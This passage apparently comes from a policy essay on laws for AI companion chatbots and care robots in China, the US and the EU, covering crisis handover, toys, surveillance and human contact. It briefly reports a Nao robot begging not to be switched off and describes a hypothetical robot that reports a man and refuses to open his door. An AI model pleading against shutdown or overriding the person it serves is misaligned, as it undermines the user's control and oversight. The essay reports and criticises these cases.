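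When a user asks to leave, for example by voice, the service must stop promptly and may not keep her talking. This is one of the few legal requirements that address a problem researchers have tested. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, a Nao robot begged not to be switched off, which would appear to break this rule.

Chinese officials weakened the rules for emergencies as they revised them. The December 2025 draft would have required human intervention when a user was in distress, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*. Under the final version, a provider that detects extreme emotion must generate calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly in danger, or the user faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact,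 but it doesn't have to put an employee in charge of the conversation.

This could be better for Joan than the draft, because her son would know far more about her than a stranger in a call centre would. But the Measures don't require a second contact or a time limit, both of which a safe handover needs, and they don't require a trained employee to take over if nobody replies.

Older users get less protection than children. Providers must give older users guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. But the ban on simulated relatives and partners covers only minors, so a company may offer an older widow a simulated husband, provided the company doesn't manipulate her or encourage her to depend on the simulation.

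董 and 汪 (2026), law scholars at Xiamen University, criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people, and propose considering mental condition too. This would matter for someone like Brian Marquis, who has dementia but is 59. Chinese law generally counts people as elderly from 60, so in China he would be too young for the special protection. But mental condition is harder to check than age, and a provider would need sensitive health information to check it.

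How far the Measures apply to physical robots is uncertain. The December 2025 draft covered "products or services", while the final version refers only to services. The Measures probably cover what a robot says, because nothing in them exempts a service that talks through a machine, but they wouldn't govern how firmly a robot's arm grips a patient. 段 and colleagues treat children's companion toys as a typical case of emotional AI in a physical body, and warn that several sets of rules can apply to one product. A companion robot may also need an expert ethics review under separate Chinese rules, because it can strongly affect people's emotions.

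Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. A large company could easily afford this, but authorities can also order it to stop the service. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

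The rules have already changed what companies offer. On the day they took effect, China's two largest AI platforms closed the services that let people create their own AI personas, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Millions of users had formed relationships with these personas and got ten days' notice. The Measures require advance notice where possible but set no minimum period. The shutdown may have kept some people from becoming dependent, but it cut off those who already were, much as Moxie's closure did.

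#### Companion laws in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have passed their own. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. The law doesn't require a human to take over the conversation or call a relative. New York has a similar law.

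SB 243 regulates chatbots, and it seems to apply even when the chatbot has a physical body. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. An ordinary smart speaker that sets timers should qualify for the exemption, but a tabletop companion that remembers Joan's grandchildren and asks after them every morning probably wouldn't. The arms and wheels of a fetching robot fall under general product safety law instead.

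Courts may also hold companies to account. 段 and colleagues report a Florida case in which a federal court let a product liability claim over a companion chatbot proceed because the claim concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. A robot maker would find it even harder to argue that it hadn't sold a product. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and someone with dementia may not remember enough to bring one.

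#### Toys that talk

China's Measures have the most specific rules for AI toys that offer continuing emotional interaction. The toy may not act as a child's virtual relative, and the provider needs a parent's consent if the child is under 14. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. The overview is sensible because it lets a parent see that a child talks to the toy for four hours a day without having to read all their conversations.

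In the EU, toy makers can usually certify their own products if they follow recognised safety standards, so Article 14 will probably not apply to most talking toys. The ban on exploiting children's vulnerability still applies. A new toy safety regulation, due to apply from August 2030, also requires makers to consider children's mental health.

American federal law requires parental consent before an online service, including a connected toy, collects personal information from a child under 13. This gives parents more control over data than over what the toy says. SB 243 adds some protections when an operator knows the user is a minor, such as a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. SB 867, a California bill introduced in January 2026, proposed halting sales of toys with companion chatbots for four years to give regulators time to write safety rules.

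### When protection requires surveillance

Before a company can contact Joan's son in a crisis, its software has to detect the crisis by analysing what she says. Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* that duties like this could turn companion robots into informants. Their example is "Chat Control", the name critics gave to a 2022 European Commission proposal against online child sexual abuse.

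The original proposal would have allowed authorities to order messaging and storage companies to scan their users' communications, even encrypted ones. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed these orders from its version in late 2025 and made scanning formally voluntary. By early 2026 it was negotiating with the European Parliament and the Commission, and they hadn't agreed on a final text.

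Akalin and Giaretta start from the proposal's definition of a communication service, which is broad enough to include some robots. One is AV1, a small robot that sits in a classroom so that a child ill at home can take part. More than 1,600 were active across Europe in December 2021. A care robot that carries video calls could also count, unless the calls were only a minor extra. If it let Joan store a video message for her nurse online, its maker might also count as a storage company.

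Such companies would have to assess the risk that people could use their service for abuse, including any risk left after precautions. No detection system is perfect, so some risk would always remain, and a regulator could keep asking them to do more. Akalin and Giaretta conclude that the companies would have a reason to monitor widely even if nobody ordered them to.

This is plausible for AV1, which connects children with other people, but less so for Joan's conversations with her robot, because the definition concerns communication between people. Akalin and Giaretta also imagine a lonely man called Frank who jokes about skipping his pills. His robot reports him to his healthcare provider and later refuses to open the door. They present the story as a warning about how monitoring could spread, but the proposal would require neither action. A report about skipped pills is more likely to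 come from a setting that Frank's family or nurse chose.

The security argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on this particular proposal. If a company can inspect what a robot sees and hears, an attacker who gets the same access can too. Research cited in the paper found that the Chinese company Unitree had shipped robots with access keys built into the software. An intruder could read private conversations in a hacked messaging app, but might also be able to move a hacked robot around someone's bedroom.

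Akalin and Giaretta recommend processing data on the robot itself wherever possible. Joan's robot could detect a fall itself and send her son a short alert, so no video of her bathroom would leave the flat. This reduces the risk from hackers and curious employees, but the robot would still report on her. A law that requires crisis detection could also make companies tell her beforehand what triggers a report and who receives it, and limit reports to a short list of serious dangers.

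### Is there a right to human contact?

A company could follow all these rules and still leave Joan without a visitor. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament called human contact a fundamental aspect of care and warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. It also accepted that robots could take over some automated tasks and make carers' work easier.

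Parliament's resolution isn't binding, so Joan couldn't use it to make an agency restore a visit it had replaced with a robot. The resolution asked the Commission to propose legislation, but the Commission didn't have to follow its recommendations. The AI Act, adopted seven years later, contains no right to care from a person.

A legal minimum for human contact would be difficult to write. If the law guaranteed 30 minutes a day, an agency could comply by sending a different stranger each morning to fill in forms, and people who wanted to be left alone would get the same visit. A better rule might require providers to ask people how much human contact they want, record how much they get, and explain any reduction after a robot arrives.
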